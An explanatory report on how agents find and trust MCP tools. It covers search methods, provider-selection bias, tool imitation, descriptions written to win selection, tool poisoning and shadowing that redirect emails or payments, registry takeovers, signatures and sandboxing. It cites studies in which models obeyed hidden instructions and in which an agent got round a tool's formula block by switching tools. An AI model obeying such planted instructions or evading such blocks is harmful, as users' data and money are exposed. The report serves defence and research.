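Like the ARD registries, Cartograph compares texts by the cosine similarity of their vectors. A small language model produces these vectors, called embeddings, from each tool's description and from the agent's request. The search has two stages. Cartograph first averages the vectors of each server's tools and compares these averages with the request. It then ranks individual tools, but only those on the best-matching servers. For a shortlist of k tools in a catalogue with an average of n tools per server, the number of servers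 it searches is

max(2, ⌊2k/n⌋ + 1),

up to the total number of servers. The brackets mean rounding down. With 374 tools on 22 servers, n is 17. For a shortlist of five, 2k/n is 10/17, which rounds down to 0, so the minimum of two applies. Cartograph ignores the other twenty servers.

Averaging a server's tool vectors can hide the right tool. Suppose the request has the vector (1, 0), and a government server offers a tax-number checker at (1, 0) and a building-permit tool at (0, 1). The server's average is (0.5, 0.5), and its similarity to the request is about 0.71. If every tool on another server calculates tax rates and has the vector (0.8, 0.6), that server scores 0.8 and ranks higher, although the government server has a perfect match. With two such tax-rate servers, Cartograph would never consider the checker.

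The full list takes 38,250 tokens, while one search with Cartograph takes 475, a reduction of 98.8%. Of those 475 tokens, 169 are for Cartograph's own three tools and 306 are for the five results. The 306 figure comes from a single measured exchange, and five definitions of average length would take about 510 tokens, so many searches will probably use somewhat more. A job that needs ten searches would still use only a small fraction of the tokens in the full list.

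The researchers tested Cartograph on 49 requests they had written, each with one correct tool. Cartograph ranked the correct tool first for 22 requests and in the top five for 40, missing the top five for nine (18%). A simpler method that counts shared words put the correct tool in the top five for 29. If an agent searched once for each of five different tools, with an independent 18% chance of missing each one, it would have about a 64% chance of missing at least one. The agent can search again in different words, provided it notices that none of the results fits.

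The test is too small to settle how well the method works. Even if the 49 requests were a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 69% and 90%. They were not, because the people who built the system wrote them, and they covered only 13 of the 22 servers. Someone who knows a catalogue may word a task more like the tool's description than an accounts clerk would. The researchers acknowledge that the results do not generalise and want a larger test with requests from other people.

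Most systems rank the descriptions that publishers write for their own tools. Cartograph is meant to rank descriptions that the operator, the organisation running the agent, writes with its own language model. The operator may consult the publisher's text but does not copy it. It then signs a "capability card" for each server, so that Cartograph can detect later changes to the text. This lets the operator describe all tools in one style, and a publisher gains less from writing a flattering description. But the signature doesn't show that the tool works or is safe, and the operator's description may be false if its model relies on false information from the publisher.

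A fixed template produced the descriptions in that test, so the 40 successes are not evidence for this idea. Some descriptions were nearly empty, such as "Server: hybrid-scraper. Contains 4 tool(s).", and one server had 29 tools with identical descriptions. Most of the nine misses involved servers with generic texts like these. In another test, the researchers used a language model to describe 119 tools on seven servers and kept the template for the rest. Cartograph put the right tool first for 24 requests instead of 22, but the misses rose from nine to eleven because the servers with richer descriptions drew requests away from the others. An operator who rewrites descriptions should therefore rewrite all of them. The researchers expect that to improve the results but have not yet tested it.

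Cartograph also checks for tools that are easily confused. It groups tools with similar vectors, writes a sample request from each tool's arguments, and measures how far the right tool scores above the highest-scoring alternative. A negative difference means that a wrong tool would score higher. The check found 49 groups containing 136 of the 374 tools, and 45 of the groups lay within a single server. An operator can run the check before any agent uses the catalogue and rewrite the descriptions that fail.

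### When search makes an agent worse

Larger tests confirm that finding the right tools is hard. *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (2025) introduced ToolRet, a benchmark with 7,600 search tasks over 43,000 tools, and compared search quality with how often agents completed their tasks. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* cites LiveMCPBench, a benchmark with 527 tools in which search errors caused about half of the agents' failures.

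Xu and colleagues provide the best evidence for ranking servers first. They searched a catalogue of 2,048 tools for a shortlist of 16. When the search compared words across all tools at once, the shortlist included the tools the task required in 19.4% of cases. Choosing the service first raised this to 77.8%. They list MCP-Zero, a 2025 system, among earlier examples of this approach. Changing the model could not fix the failed searches, because the search didn't depend on the model that would use the results.

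But an agent can also do worse with search than with every tool loaded. The seven simulated applications in ComplexMCP include a messaging app and a shop, and their tools often depend on each other. Li and colleagues gave two models 47 tasks, three times each:

| How the model gets its tools | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 or more loaded | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| One search at the start, 30 tools | 13.5% | 11.3% |
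| One search at the start, 60 tools | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| The model searches as it works | 36.9% | 25.5% |

The researchers suggest that search misses tools a task needs only indirectly. To send a message, the model may first have to look up the recipient's ID and unblock the contact, but a search for "send a message" may not return the tools for those steps. An accounts agent could have the same problem if it had to unlock a supplier's record before scheduling a payment. Li and colleagues note that the tools in earlier benchmarks, including LiveMCPBench and MCP-Bench, have few such dependencies.

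Search lowered Claude Opus 4's success in ComplexMCP but raised the same model's accuracy by 25 points in Anthropic's tests. The results may differ because Anthropic's tasks depended less on hidden steps. ComplexMCP also used the same small embedding model as Cartograph, so a better search might have reduced the loss. Neither result shows how the newest models would do. A developer should run the agent's real tasks both ways before switching to search, and load tools together when one depends on another. Anthropic's own browser tools all load as soon as a search finds the set.

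### Letting the model write code

A model that can write programs can also look up tool definitions itself. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes a method in which the host presents each server as a folder and each tool as a file. The model lists the folders, opens the files it needs and writes a program that calls those tools. Anthropic gives an example in which this reduces token use from 150,000 to 2,000, but doesn't explain how it arrived at these numbers.

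The program can also process results before the model sees them. To compare 2,000 invoices with the ledger, an accounts agent could write a loop that returns only the mismatches. With ordinary tool calls, all 2,000 records would pass through the context window, and the model might make mistakes when copying figures between calls. In Anthropic's later tests of a feature that lets Claude call tools from code, average token use on complex research tasks fell by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. That is still a vendor's figure, but a developer's saving will probably be closer to it than to the 98.7% in the example.

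Running code that a model has just written requires a sandbox, limits on computing resources, and monitoring. Anyone reviewing the agent's actions also has to understand a program instead of a single call. This is too much trouble for one tax check. The method is better suited to month-end reconciliation, or to agents that already run code. In *Code execution with MCP*, a note on Anthropic's post, Willison (2025) writes that he no longer uses MCP with coding agents, because command-line programs and code libraries work better for him.

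### Favouring one provider

*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested how models choose when several tools would do the job equally well. The study used ten groups of five interchangeable tools, such as weather or translation services, with 100 requests for each group. Each model received every request five times, with the tool list rotated so that each tool came first once.

The researchers measured bias by comparing the model's choices with an even split. If P₁ to P₅ are the shares of requests that went to each of the five tools, the bias is

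½ × (|P₁ − 0.2| + |P₂ − 0.2| + … + |P₅ − 0.2|).

The measure is the share of choices that would have to move to another tool to make the split even. It is 0 for an even split and 0.8 for a model that always picks the same tool. The researchers also calculated it for positions in the list.

All seven models in the main comparison were biased. Gemini 2.5 Flash had bias scores of 0.365 for tools and 0.306 for positions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was less biased by tool (0.249) and more biased by position (0.504). Most models also favoured the same tools, so a provider could gain or lose business across many AI products at once. The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a tool's description matched the request, and small changes to a description could shift choices noticeably. Training a model further on text about one tool also made it favour that tool.

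These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the bias in current models is unknown. The experiment also assumed that the tools were equally good. An accounts agent choosing among four tax checkers has no guarantee of that, and the checker with the best-matching description may have the oldest data.

Blankenstein and colleagues propose filtering the list to suitable tools and then picking one at random, which greatly reduced the bias in their tests. Random selection is fair to providers but works badly for an accounts department, because two invoices from the same supplier could go to different checkers and get different answers. The department would do better to compare the four checkers once on tax numbers whose status it already knows, then have the program always use the best one instead of letting the model choose.

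## How an agent ends up with the wrong or a hostile tool

The accounts department will learn which of four tax checkers are careless by testing them on numbers whose status it knows. It may not learn that one is dishonest, because the publisher can make a server pass the test and misbehave later. The model has even less information, because it never sees the code and has to choose by a name, description and schema that the publisher wrote. These are meant to explain the tool, but a dishonest publisher can use them to get a bad tool chosen or to give the model orders.

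### Four failures

| Failure | What the attacker controls | What the user might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a trusted tool | A server whose tool copies the name, description or schema of the trusted one | A normal-looking result, unless the user checks which server ran the call |
| A description written to win selection | The wording of their own tool's metadata | Perhaps higher fees or poorer data |
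| Tool poisoning | Instructions to the model, hidden in metadata or in a tool's results | Extra calls or odd arguments, if the application displays them |
| Malicious code in a working server | The program behind the tool | Usually nothing, because the tool does its job |

In the invoice job, an imitation of the company's tax checker would receive the supplier's details and could report any number as valid. A rival checker with an inflated description might work properly but charge twice as much. A poisoned currency converter could have a description that includes an instruction to the model to alter a payment. An email server with malicious code might deliver every invoice correctly but also send a copy to the server's owner. A more careful model would not help in that last case, because the description is accurate but leaves out the copying.

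Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "tool poisoning" more broadly in *TRUSTDESC*, to cover both hidden commands (explicit poisoning) and exaggerated claims (implicit poisoning). The two need different defences, because a filter that looks for commands won't catch exaggerated claims. The researchers conclude from their analysis of real attacks that adversaries rarely put malicious code in tools, probably because malware detection works well. But scanners may also be missing some cases, because code that adds an extra recipient to an email looks much like ordinary email code.

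### An honest server and a hostile one

Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, measured how often imitation works. They connected an AI client to two MCP servers, one honest and one hostile. The honest server had a single tool, "data_fetch_and_store", which fetched a dataset and stored it at a given destination. The hostile server also had one tool, and the researchers varied three things about it:

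- Its name was either unrelated to the task or identical to the honest tool's name.
- Its description was unrelated, copied, or "enhanced", meaning that it described the same task and added claims of official approval and security.
- Its schema was either incompatible, with arguments unrelated to the task, or compatible, so that it accepted the dataset and destination.

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 conditions. The researchers wrote ten requests for the same job and ran each one five times per condition on each of five models. That made 50 trials per condition for each model, or 3,000 in total. In each trial, the model could choose the honest tool, choose the hostile tool, or ask the user. The researchers call choosing the hostile tool "misbinding", because a request meant for one provider goes to another.

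In four of the six conditions with an unrelated name, no model chose the hostile tool or asked the user. The table shows the other eight conditions. Each figure is the percentage of trials in which the model chose the hostile tool, and the figure in brackets is the percentage in which it asked the user. GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 never asked.

| Name | Description | Schema | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
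|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Copied | Compatible | 0 | 0 | 22 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Unrelated | Enhanced | Compatible | 4 | 20 | 50 | 42 (56) | 0 (22) |
| Identical | Unrelated | Incompatible | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 (20) | 0 (2) |
| Identical | Unrelated | Compatible | 12 | 40 | 28 | 60 (22) | 0 (22) |
| Identical | Copied | Incompatible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (46) | 0 (22) |
| Identical | Copied | Compatible | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84 (16) | 6 (94) |
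| Identical | Enhanced | Incompatible | 4 | 18 | 56 | 2 (52) | 0 (24) |
| Identical | Enhanced | Compatible | 96 | 100 | 100 | 70 (30) | 26 (74) |

A copied name alone misled a model in only one of 250 trials. But when the name, description and schema all matched, three models chose the hostile tool every time, and no model ever chose the honest tool without asking. Half of the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider, but this didn't help, presumably because the models could not tell which tool belonged to that provider.

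When the hostile tool had an unrelated name but an enhanced description and a compatible schema, DeepSeek V3 still chose it in half of its trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 42%. Rejecting duplicate names would therefore stop only some imitations.

### Why the schema mattered most

When a hostile tool had the same name as the legitimate one and a copy of its description, changing only its schema from incompatible to compatible raised the average rate at which models chose it from 0 to 78%. This is probably because models check whether a tool's arguments can express the request. The user wanted a particular dataset stored at a particular destination, and the incompatible tool had no arguments for either.

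An independent experiment without an attacker supports this explanation. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) gave five other models tools that could all do the job and differed in only one part of their metadata. They estimated each part's effect as a coefficient β, adjusted for the tool's position in the list, where a tool with the favoured version was exp(β) times as likely to be chosen as one without it. Among effects clearly different from zero, the median size was 3.82 for schemas (about 46 times as likely) and 1.48 for server names (about 4 times as likely). Tool names rarely had a clear effect.

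Their tests with an email tool show that models' choices depend on details of a tool's schema. When the researchers renamed the argument "to" as "recipient_id", models chose the renamed tool in only 1% to 10% of trials, compared with 35% to 51% when the new name was "receiver". The name "recipient_id" suggests an internal identifier, but the requests contained an email address. When a request included sending a copy to a second person and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool every time.

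A schema is also easy to copy, because anyone who can connect to a legitimate server can send "tools/list" and read the schemas of all its tools.

When everything matches, the model sees two nearly identical definitions, and nothing in the text favours the hostile one. A model that guessed would choose it about half the time, so something else must explain the rates of 100%, perhaps the order of the list or the way the client handled duplicate names. Anbiaee and colleagues do not report varying the order. In one of Li, Qiao and Gao's email and software tasks, four of five models chose the first of three tools in 79% to 96% of trials when only the tools' names differed.

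The three scores of 100% might therefore have been much lower if the honest server had been listed first. The compatible schema probably removed the only reason to reject the hostile tool, so the choice came down to list order. An accounts department should not have to rely on that order to send a payment to the right provider.

### What asking the user achieves

Claude Sonnet 5 had the best results in the experiment because it usually asked the user when two tools looked alike. Asking stops the hostile tool from running unnoticed and gives the user a chance to investigate. But Anbiaee and colleagues point out that it does not link the tool to a verified provider. The user sees two tools with the same name and description and knows no more about their origin than the model does. If the application also shows each server's self-reported name, the attacker can copy that too.

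To answer well, she needs information from outside the tools' own text, such as each server's address and a record of who approved it. If she has that information, the host could have used it without asking her. Her answer applies to only one call, so the host may ask her again for the next invoice.

Questions also take up the user's attention. When the hostile tool had the honest tool's name and description but could not accept the request, Claude Sonnet 5 asked the user in 22% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 46%. In a separate test with ten such hostile tools, Claude Sonnet 5 asked every time. An attacker could therefore make an agent tiresome to use without getting a tool chosen. Users are unlikely to give careful answers to a steady stream of questions about nearly identical tools, since most testers in Anthropic's permission experiment approved a clearly dangerous command.

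### How far the experiment carries

The experiment covers one harmless task with two tools and starts with the hostile server already connected. The rates could differ for payments, where a model may be more cautious, or with a list of forty tools. Most of the five models now have successors. Anbiaee and colleagues warn against treating the results as a safety ranking of the models.

Further tests show that the high rates for close imitations are more dependable than any single figure for a partial imitation. The researchers repeated some conditions with five unrelated names and five enhanced descriptions. When the hostile tool had an identical name, an enhanced description and a compatible schema, the results barely changed with the wording. With an unrelated name, they changed a lot. GPT-5.4's rate of hostile choices averaged 25% across the five names, against 4% in the main test. The effect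 of adding more hostile tools also varied by model. With an identical name, an unrelated description and a compatible schema, going from one hostile tool to ten raised Qwen3.7 Max's rate from 40% to 100% but lowered DeepSeek V3's from 28% to 0.

Applications also differ in whether the model can see which server a tool comes from. Some model providers reject a list with two tools of the same name, so the host has to rename or drop one. Stacklok's *Tool aggregation* describes a gateway that by default puts the operator's own identifier for the server in front of every tool name, but can be set to keep only the first server's tool when names clash. Agno's *Namespaced MCP tools prevent collisions in multi-server environments* (2025) introduced an optional server prefix in its agent framework. According to Model Context Protocol's *Session groups*, the official Python library lets a developer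 supply a naming rule, and newer connections may not include a server's name. Spring's documentation for its Java framework describes a default that adds a counter to duplicate names, as in "alt_1_toolName", which shows the model that the tools are different but not who provides them.

A prefix helps only if the host also uses it to select which tool to run. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, examined four desktop applications in mid-2025. One of them, the coding tool Cursor, put the server's name in front of each tool name, so the model could choose correctly between two tools called "send_email". But Cursor then ignored the prefix and ran whichever of the two came first in its list, so it could run the wrong tool even when the model had chosen the right one. The accounts department can test for this by connecting two harmless servers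 with identically named tools and checking which one runs.

### Descriptions written to win

An attacker can also get a tool chosen without imitating another one, by making its name and description more appealing to agents. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) automates this. A language model writes a new name and description for a tool, leaving its schema unchanged, and the researchers count how often an agent based on the same model chooses it over four rivals. The researchers give the model the result and have it try again, for up to ten rounds, then keep the version the agent chose most often.

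The researchers reused Blankenstein and colleagues' design of ten groups of interchangeable tools and shuffled the order of the tools. For comparison, they also added the same passage of praise to each tool's original description, claiming among other things that the tool was the most effective and had many users. The table shows how often a model chose the promoted tool, as an average percentage.

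| Model | Original text | Rewritten over ten rounds | Fixed praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2 | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 19.0 | 73.6 | 76.4 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9 | 50.7 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9 | 48.7 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9 | 45.9 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 19.8 | 34.0 | 38.1 |

The fixed praise did better than the automated rewriting on five of the six models, averaging 65% against 56%. A publisher needs no special skill to exploit this weakness, and may do so without thinking of it as an attack. The automated figures are also slightly inflated, since they come from the best of up to ten attempts. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and several are small, so the table is a poor guide to what the strongest current models would do.

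The promoted tools in this test all worked. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) tested a more damaging case, in which the competitors are fakes that have a description but no working code. In their system, LLMCert-T, a search picks a shortlist of ten from a library of 300 tools. A small language model adds five fakes to the library, with copied schemas and with labels that suggest a newer or official version. After the agent chooses, the small model writes new fakes based on that choice, for up to ten rounds. A trial counts as a success only if the agent chooses a suitable tool in every round.

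From 1,000 trials, the researchers calculated an upper limit on the true success rate, with 95% confidence. For Llama 3.1-8B, this limit was 81% without fakes, 50% after one round and 20% after ten. The other three models, which had between 4 and 14 billion parameters, also ended at about 20%. The ten-round figure sounds worse than it is because a single mistake fails the whole trial, so the fall from 81% to 50% is the more useful comparison for the choice of a single tool. If each round had been an independent choice with a 50% chance of success, only about 0.1% of trials would have succeeded in all ten, so the failures must have been concentrated in some of the requests.

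Better search would have prevented only part of this. In another version of the test, which flooded the library with near-duplicates, the fakes pushed the correct tool off the shortlist in 21% of trials after one round and 89% after ten. But even when the researchers made sure the shortlist contained a correct tool, the limit after ten rounds of officially labelled fakes was only 43%. The test is harsh in one respect, since a real publisher rarely gets to adjust a tool after each choice a particular agent makes. The four models were also small. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) shows that an attacker can target the search and the model together, using tool descriptions designed to get past both.

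Ye and colleagues found an example in ordinary commerce when they compared two public MCP servers, Context7 and exa-mcp-server, which both retrieve current documentation for programmers. The description of exa's tool strongly encouraged models to use it for any task involving code and praised the quality of its results. Even when a user followed Context7's official instructions and asked for Context7 by name, the model could call exa's tool instead. This can override a user's decision even if nobody intended harm. If two tax checkers competed in the same way, the accounts agent might ignore the department's choice of supplier.

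### Tool poisoning

A poisoned tool can do damage even if the model never calls it, because the model still reads its description in the prompt.

Li and Gao tested this on Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop with three models (Claude Desktop supported only one of them). They hid instructions of three kinds in tool descriptions. Some told the model to use the application's built-in tools, for example to read a private file. Others told it to reveal the conversation or its standing instructions, or to misuse a tool from another server. In a second version, the tool's description was clean, but the tool returned a false error message that led the model to fetch and send more information. The researchers ran each combination five times. The totals across applications and kinds of instruction are:

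| Model | Obeyed a poisoned description | Obeyed a false error message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 of 45 runs | 31 of 45 runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51 of 60 runs | 58 of 60 runs |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44 of 45 runs | 43 of 45 runs |

The researchers ran each combination only five times, so they claim that the attacks are feasible, not that they succeed at these rates. The models are also more than a year old, and their makers have had time to train newer ones to resist such attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes identified the instructions as abnormal in its displayed reasoning but followed them anyway, which suggests that recognising an attack is not enough to prevent it. Claude Desktop occasionally blocked a call, but sometimes it displayed a refusal and then ran the tool.

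False error messages are harder to catch in advance than poisoned descriptions, because the server sends these messages only while the agent is working. Someone who reads every description before connecting a server will not see the false errors.

**Interference with other tools.** For an accounts department, the most serious of these attacks is what Li and Gao call tool shadowing. (Palo Alto Networks used "shadowing" to mean copying an Agent Card.) One tool's description contains instructions for the model to change the arguments it gives to another, legitimate tool. In the test, the model sent an email to the attacker's address instead of the one the user had given. The attack worked in most of the combinations with Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. Three of the four applications hid the details of the call by default, so the user saw only that the email had gone out.

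The same method could replace a supplier's account number in a payment call. The bank's server would receive a correctly formed request from an authorised customer, and the log would show a call to the right tool. To find the cause, somebody would have to compare the account number with the invoice and then read the descriptions of tools the agent never used.

### Hostile servers in public registries

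Li and Gao collected 67,057 server listings from six registries in June and July 2025. Their scanner found suspicious descriptions on 18 servers, so openly poisoned descriptions were rare at that time. It also found exploitable flaws in the code of 833 servers. These flaws are usually honest mistakes, but an attacker who can influence a tool's arguments may be able to use them. The count is old for such a fast-growing field. It also misses servers that behave well until people have installed them, and descriptions that merely exaggerate.

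The study found more ways to take over servers that people already trusted. In 212 cases, a registry still listed a server whose owner had deleted the GitHub account behind it, so anyone could register the account name and publish a different server at the old address. In another 304 cases, the owner had renamed the account, and GitHub forwards visitors to the new address only until somebody else claims the old name. The registry mcp.so also displayed nine GitHub access tokens that owners had mistakenly pasted into their sample configurations. Five still worked in July 2025 and could have let a stranger rewrite the owners' servers.

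The researchers tested whether these takeovers were possible but did not carry them out, so the figures count possible takeovers rather than actual attacks. Even a familiar listing with a long history may now connect the accounts department to a server run by different people. A server can also change after the company has approved it, even if its owner stays the same.

### Comparison with look-alike software packages

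Programmers have faced similar attacks for years in package registries such as NPM and PyPI. An attacker may publish a package under a name easily confused with a popular one, or claim an address that its owner has abandoned. Li and Gao expect the same with MCP servers, such as a "github-mcp" that people mistake for "github". Anbiaee and colleagues consider confusion over package names the closest precedent for misbinding. The people who run package registries learned from it that a familiar name proves little, and that they need to tie software to an authenticated publisher. Many local MCP servers are packages from these registries, so the old attacks still work on them.

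A programmer usually picks a package once and writes its exact name into a file, which the computer uses to fetch the package each time, so an attacker has to exploit a typing error or a moment of confusion. But a model may choose a tool again for every invoice, and it chooses by meaning, so it can pick a tool with a completely different name if the description and schema suit the request.

Tool descriptions can also do more harm than package descriptions. A misleading package description can only persuade a person to install bad software. A tool description becomes part of the agent's prompt, so it can make the agent redirect a payment even if the agent never calls the hostile server. Scanning the server's code for malware would not detect this, because the harmful part is a sentence in ordinary language.

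Attackers can also test tool descriptions in private before using them. Programmers differ in what they notice, but thousands of companies may use the same model, and anyone can try descriptions on it. Descriptions that work on one model often work on others too. In a further test by Sneh and colleagues, which paired different models, an agent based on DeepSeek chose the promoted tool about 60% of the time, whichever model had written the description. Agents based on Gemini and Llama chose it 20% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

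In one respect, a model can be a better safeguard than a package installer. If a programmer mistypes a name, the installer fetches whatever package has that name. A model can see both tools' definitions, and Claude Sonnet 5 stopped to ask about the two matching tools in 94% of trials.

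## Checking that a tool can be trusted, before and after it is connected

Suppose the accounts agent has found TaxCheck's Swiss tax-number checker, which nobody at the company has used before. The company needs to know who runs the server, whether it is the version a reviewer examined, whether it works as described, and how much harm it could do. Once the server is in use, the company also needs to notice if it changes. Each of these questions usually needs a separate check.

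### Who runs it?

Publishers can use digital signatures to show that a document comes from them. TaxCheck would create a pair of keys, which are very large numbers, keep the private key secret and publish the public key. Its software would compute a signature from the document and the private key, and anyone could use the public key to check that the signature matches the document. If somebody changes a single character, the check fails, and nobody can produce a valid signature for the new text without the private key.

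A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this text. It does not prove who that person is, since anyone can create a key pair and publish the public key under the name "National Tax Authority". It also does not prove that the text is true. If TaxCheck signs a promise of daily updates but its data are two years old, the signature is still valid.

Version 1.0 of A2A lets publishers sign their Agent Cards. If an attacker copies a bank's card and changes the address, the bank's signature becomes invalid. But the attacker can delete the signature or sign the altered card with another key, so the accounts agent's program has to reject unsigned cards and must already know which key is the bank's. A company can get that key when it signs up for the bank's service, but it has no such opportunity with an agent that its own agent has just found.

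In ARD, a tool's catalogue entry can include an optional trust manifest. According to *AI Catalog Spec*, a manifest can contain the publisher's identity, links to audits, a record of where the tool came from, and a signature. Google describes the manifest as a "cryptographic layer for proving agent authenticity". *AI Catalog* defines three levels of conformance, the highest of which is "Trusted". This level describes the metadata a catalogue contains, not whether the tools in it can be trusted.

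In the simplest arrangement, TaxCheck's manifest gives an address on taxcheck.example as its identity, and the client downloads the public key from there. As specification.website explains, this check is circular because someone who can change the catalogue on taxcheck.example can also replace the key and sign a false manifest that passes. The signature therefore doesn't reveal the kind of break-in it is meant to detect. HTTPS already proves that the file came from the domain, so the signature adds almost nothing.

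The signature also covers only the manifest, not the rest of the catalogue entry, so an attacker could change the server's address there and leave the signature valid. specification.website used to sign its own catalogue this way and stopped for these reasons. A signature is more trustworthy if the client gets the key from somewhere a break-in at the site would not affect, such as a separately signed DNS record or a copy the company saved earlier. Even then, a signed link to an audit shows only that the publisher claims to have passed one, and the company should confirm it with the auditor.

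*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) avoids the circular check by keeping the keys on the company's side. A server publishes a short signed document with its identity, its version and the most sensitive class of data it may handle. Before any tool call, the host looks for the signing key in its own list, which the operator set up in advance. The list also limits the classes of data that each key can approve, so a publisher with a key for internal data cannot clear itself for anything more sensitive. The host then checks the signature and, if the document names web hosts, checks that the server is at one of them.

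Metere had a small language model, Llama 3.2, write forged documents, and the system rejected all 14,378 of them. This was predictable, because the model had no private key. A smaller, more useful set of tests revealed that an earlier version accepted a valid document that an attacker had copied to a different server. The list of web hosts prevents this, but publishers may leave it out. Metere's company, Enclawed, makes the system and ran all the tests.

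So far, public servers do not publish such documents. Metere built the system to use Google's Gmail server, which has none, so Enclawed signs its own record of that connection. A company that wants to use TaxCheck today would have to do something similar, such as getting the server's address from the tax authority or a contract and having the host refuse any other.

A failed identity check is visible if the program reports an unknown key or address and stops. Metere's system has a strict version that stops and an open version that warns and lets the host continue. The warnings help only if someone reads them. A stolen private key produces no error, because the thief's signatures are valid.

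### Is it the reviewed version?

If TaxCheck's server runs on the company's own computer, the reviewer can record a hash of the package. A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file produces a different value. The installer can then refuse a package whose hash does not match. A matching hash proves that the package is the one the reviewer examined, but not that the reviewer understood it.

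A package usually loads other packages, which can change while its own version stays the same. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *ProbeID*) saw this while monitoring public MCP servers. When they had to reinstall four servers, they used the same version numbers, but three tools then returned error messages in a different form. They traced the change to a library that checks arguments. The servers' shared toolkit accepts a wide range of versions of that library, and the installer had picked a new one.

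The change was harmless, but a hostile version of the library could have arrived the same way. A company can prevent this with a lockfile, which lists the exact version and hash of every package the server needs. The company can also save the complete installed program and run only that copy.

None of this works for a remote server, because the company never receives the code and cannot rely on the version number the server reports. The host can hash the tool definitions it gets from "tools/list" to detect any change to a description or schema. But Chen and colleagues point out that the hash stays the same if only the tool's behaviour changes.

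The Linux Foundation has taken on a specification called TRACE for evidence of which software ran and which policies it enforced. If TaxCheck supplied such evidence, the company could check whether the software that ran was the version it had reviewed. MCP does not require operators to provide this evidence, so the check would depend on TaxCheck's cooperation.

### Does it match its description?

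The easiest check is to test TaxCheck on numbers whose status the department already knows, including cancelled numbers and correctly formatted numbers that no authority ever issued. If TaxCheck passes, the department knows that it answered those inputs correctly on that day, but not how it handles other inputs or what else it does with the data it receives.

If the source code is available, the company can also stop relying on the publisher's description. TRUSTDESC, the system by Ye and colleagues, uses a language model to write a new description from the code. In Cartograph, the operator writes the descriptions instead of the publisher, but they may still draw on the publisher's text.

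TRUSTDESC generates a tool's description from its code in three steps. First, it keeps only the code that can run when someone calls the tool. One server contains a function that can filter research papers by year, but its search tool never uses that option, so a model that read all the code might wrongly describe the tool as having a year filter. Second, TRUSTDESC deletes comments, cuts names to 20 characters and removes words such as "best", so that a publisher cannot use them to influence the model that writes the description. Third, an agent tests every claim in the description that it can. In one case, the model wrote that a spreadsheet tool adds a missing equals sign to a formula. The test produced an error, and the system corrected the description.

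The researchers tested TRUSTDESC on 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. With the publishers' descriptions, an agent completed 175 of 208 tasks (84.1%). With the descriptions TRUSTDESC generated, it completed an average of 182.5 (87.7%) across the four models that wrote them. The gain is small, and a model had derived half of the tasks from the generated descriptions, which may have favoured them. But the test suggests that an agent loses little when it no longer sees the publisher's text. With Gemini 3 Flash, generating a description cost about 1.3 cents and took 26 seconds.

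The researchers also collected seven published examples of tool poisoning, five with hidden instructions and two with exaggerated claims. None of the harmful text appeared in the new descriptions. In another test, a model renamed functions and variables to make a tool sound better, revising the names over 15 rounds. Agents chose the altered tool over the original in 45% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, and the rate did not rise over time. An attacker could simply use the names from the best round, but with only twelve tools, the 67% could be due to chance.

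An accurate description can also make an agent safer even when the tool isn't malicious. One spreadsheet tool blocks certain dangerous formulas, but its original description omitted this restriction. When an agent got an error from the block, it wrote the same formula using a different tool without the block. A generated description included the restriction, which let the model refuse the task before calling any tool.

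TRUSTDESC needs the source code and assumes that the code is not malicious, so Ye and colleagues exclude remote servers. They drew 20 servers at random and dropped eight that were remote or required a paid account. TaxCheck would also be excluded if it ran only on its owner's computers. Publishing its code would not solve the problem, because the company could not confirm that the server runs that code. Generated descriptions also do not protect against instructions that a server puts into its results, such as the false error messages that misled models in Li and Gao's tests.

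### What could it do at worst?

None of these checks rules out a hostile server, so the company should also limit the damage one could do and send each tool only the data it needs. A tax checker needs a tax number and perhaps a country, but not the invoice, the ledger or anyone's password.

When a host connects to an MCP server, the model can typically use every tool on it, including tools the operator adds later. Metere's system instead keeps a closed list of permitted tools for each server. For Gmail, the list includes tools for searching messages and creating drafts. If the model calls a tool that deletes messages, the host blocks the call before sending anything over the network.

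Llama 3.2 also tried to get past this list with 27,025 different tool names, using added spaces, look-alike letters and extra commands, but the host refused them all. Because the host accepts only exact matches, this result mostly confirms that the program works as its author intended. In a live test with Gmail, the host allowed a listed tool and blocked an unlisted one.

The list does not control what a permitted tool does or inspect the data it receives. Permissions that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists this MCP risk as "tool chaining abuse". An agent that can read the ledger and send email can leak the ledger, even if both tools work correctly. The company should therefore review everything the agent can do as a whole. Refused calls appear in the host's log, and a sudden series of them may mean that hostile instructions have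 reached the model.

Isolation limits what a faulty or malicious server can reach. A local server can run in a sandbox that allows access to only one folder and one network address. The sandbox blocks connections to any other address and can record the attempts. The operator has to set this up because an agent's own sandbox may not cover its MCP servers. Codex's sandbox, for example, does not cover them.

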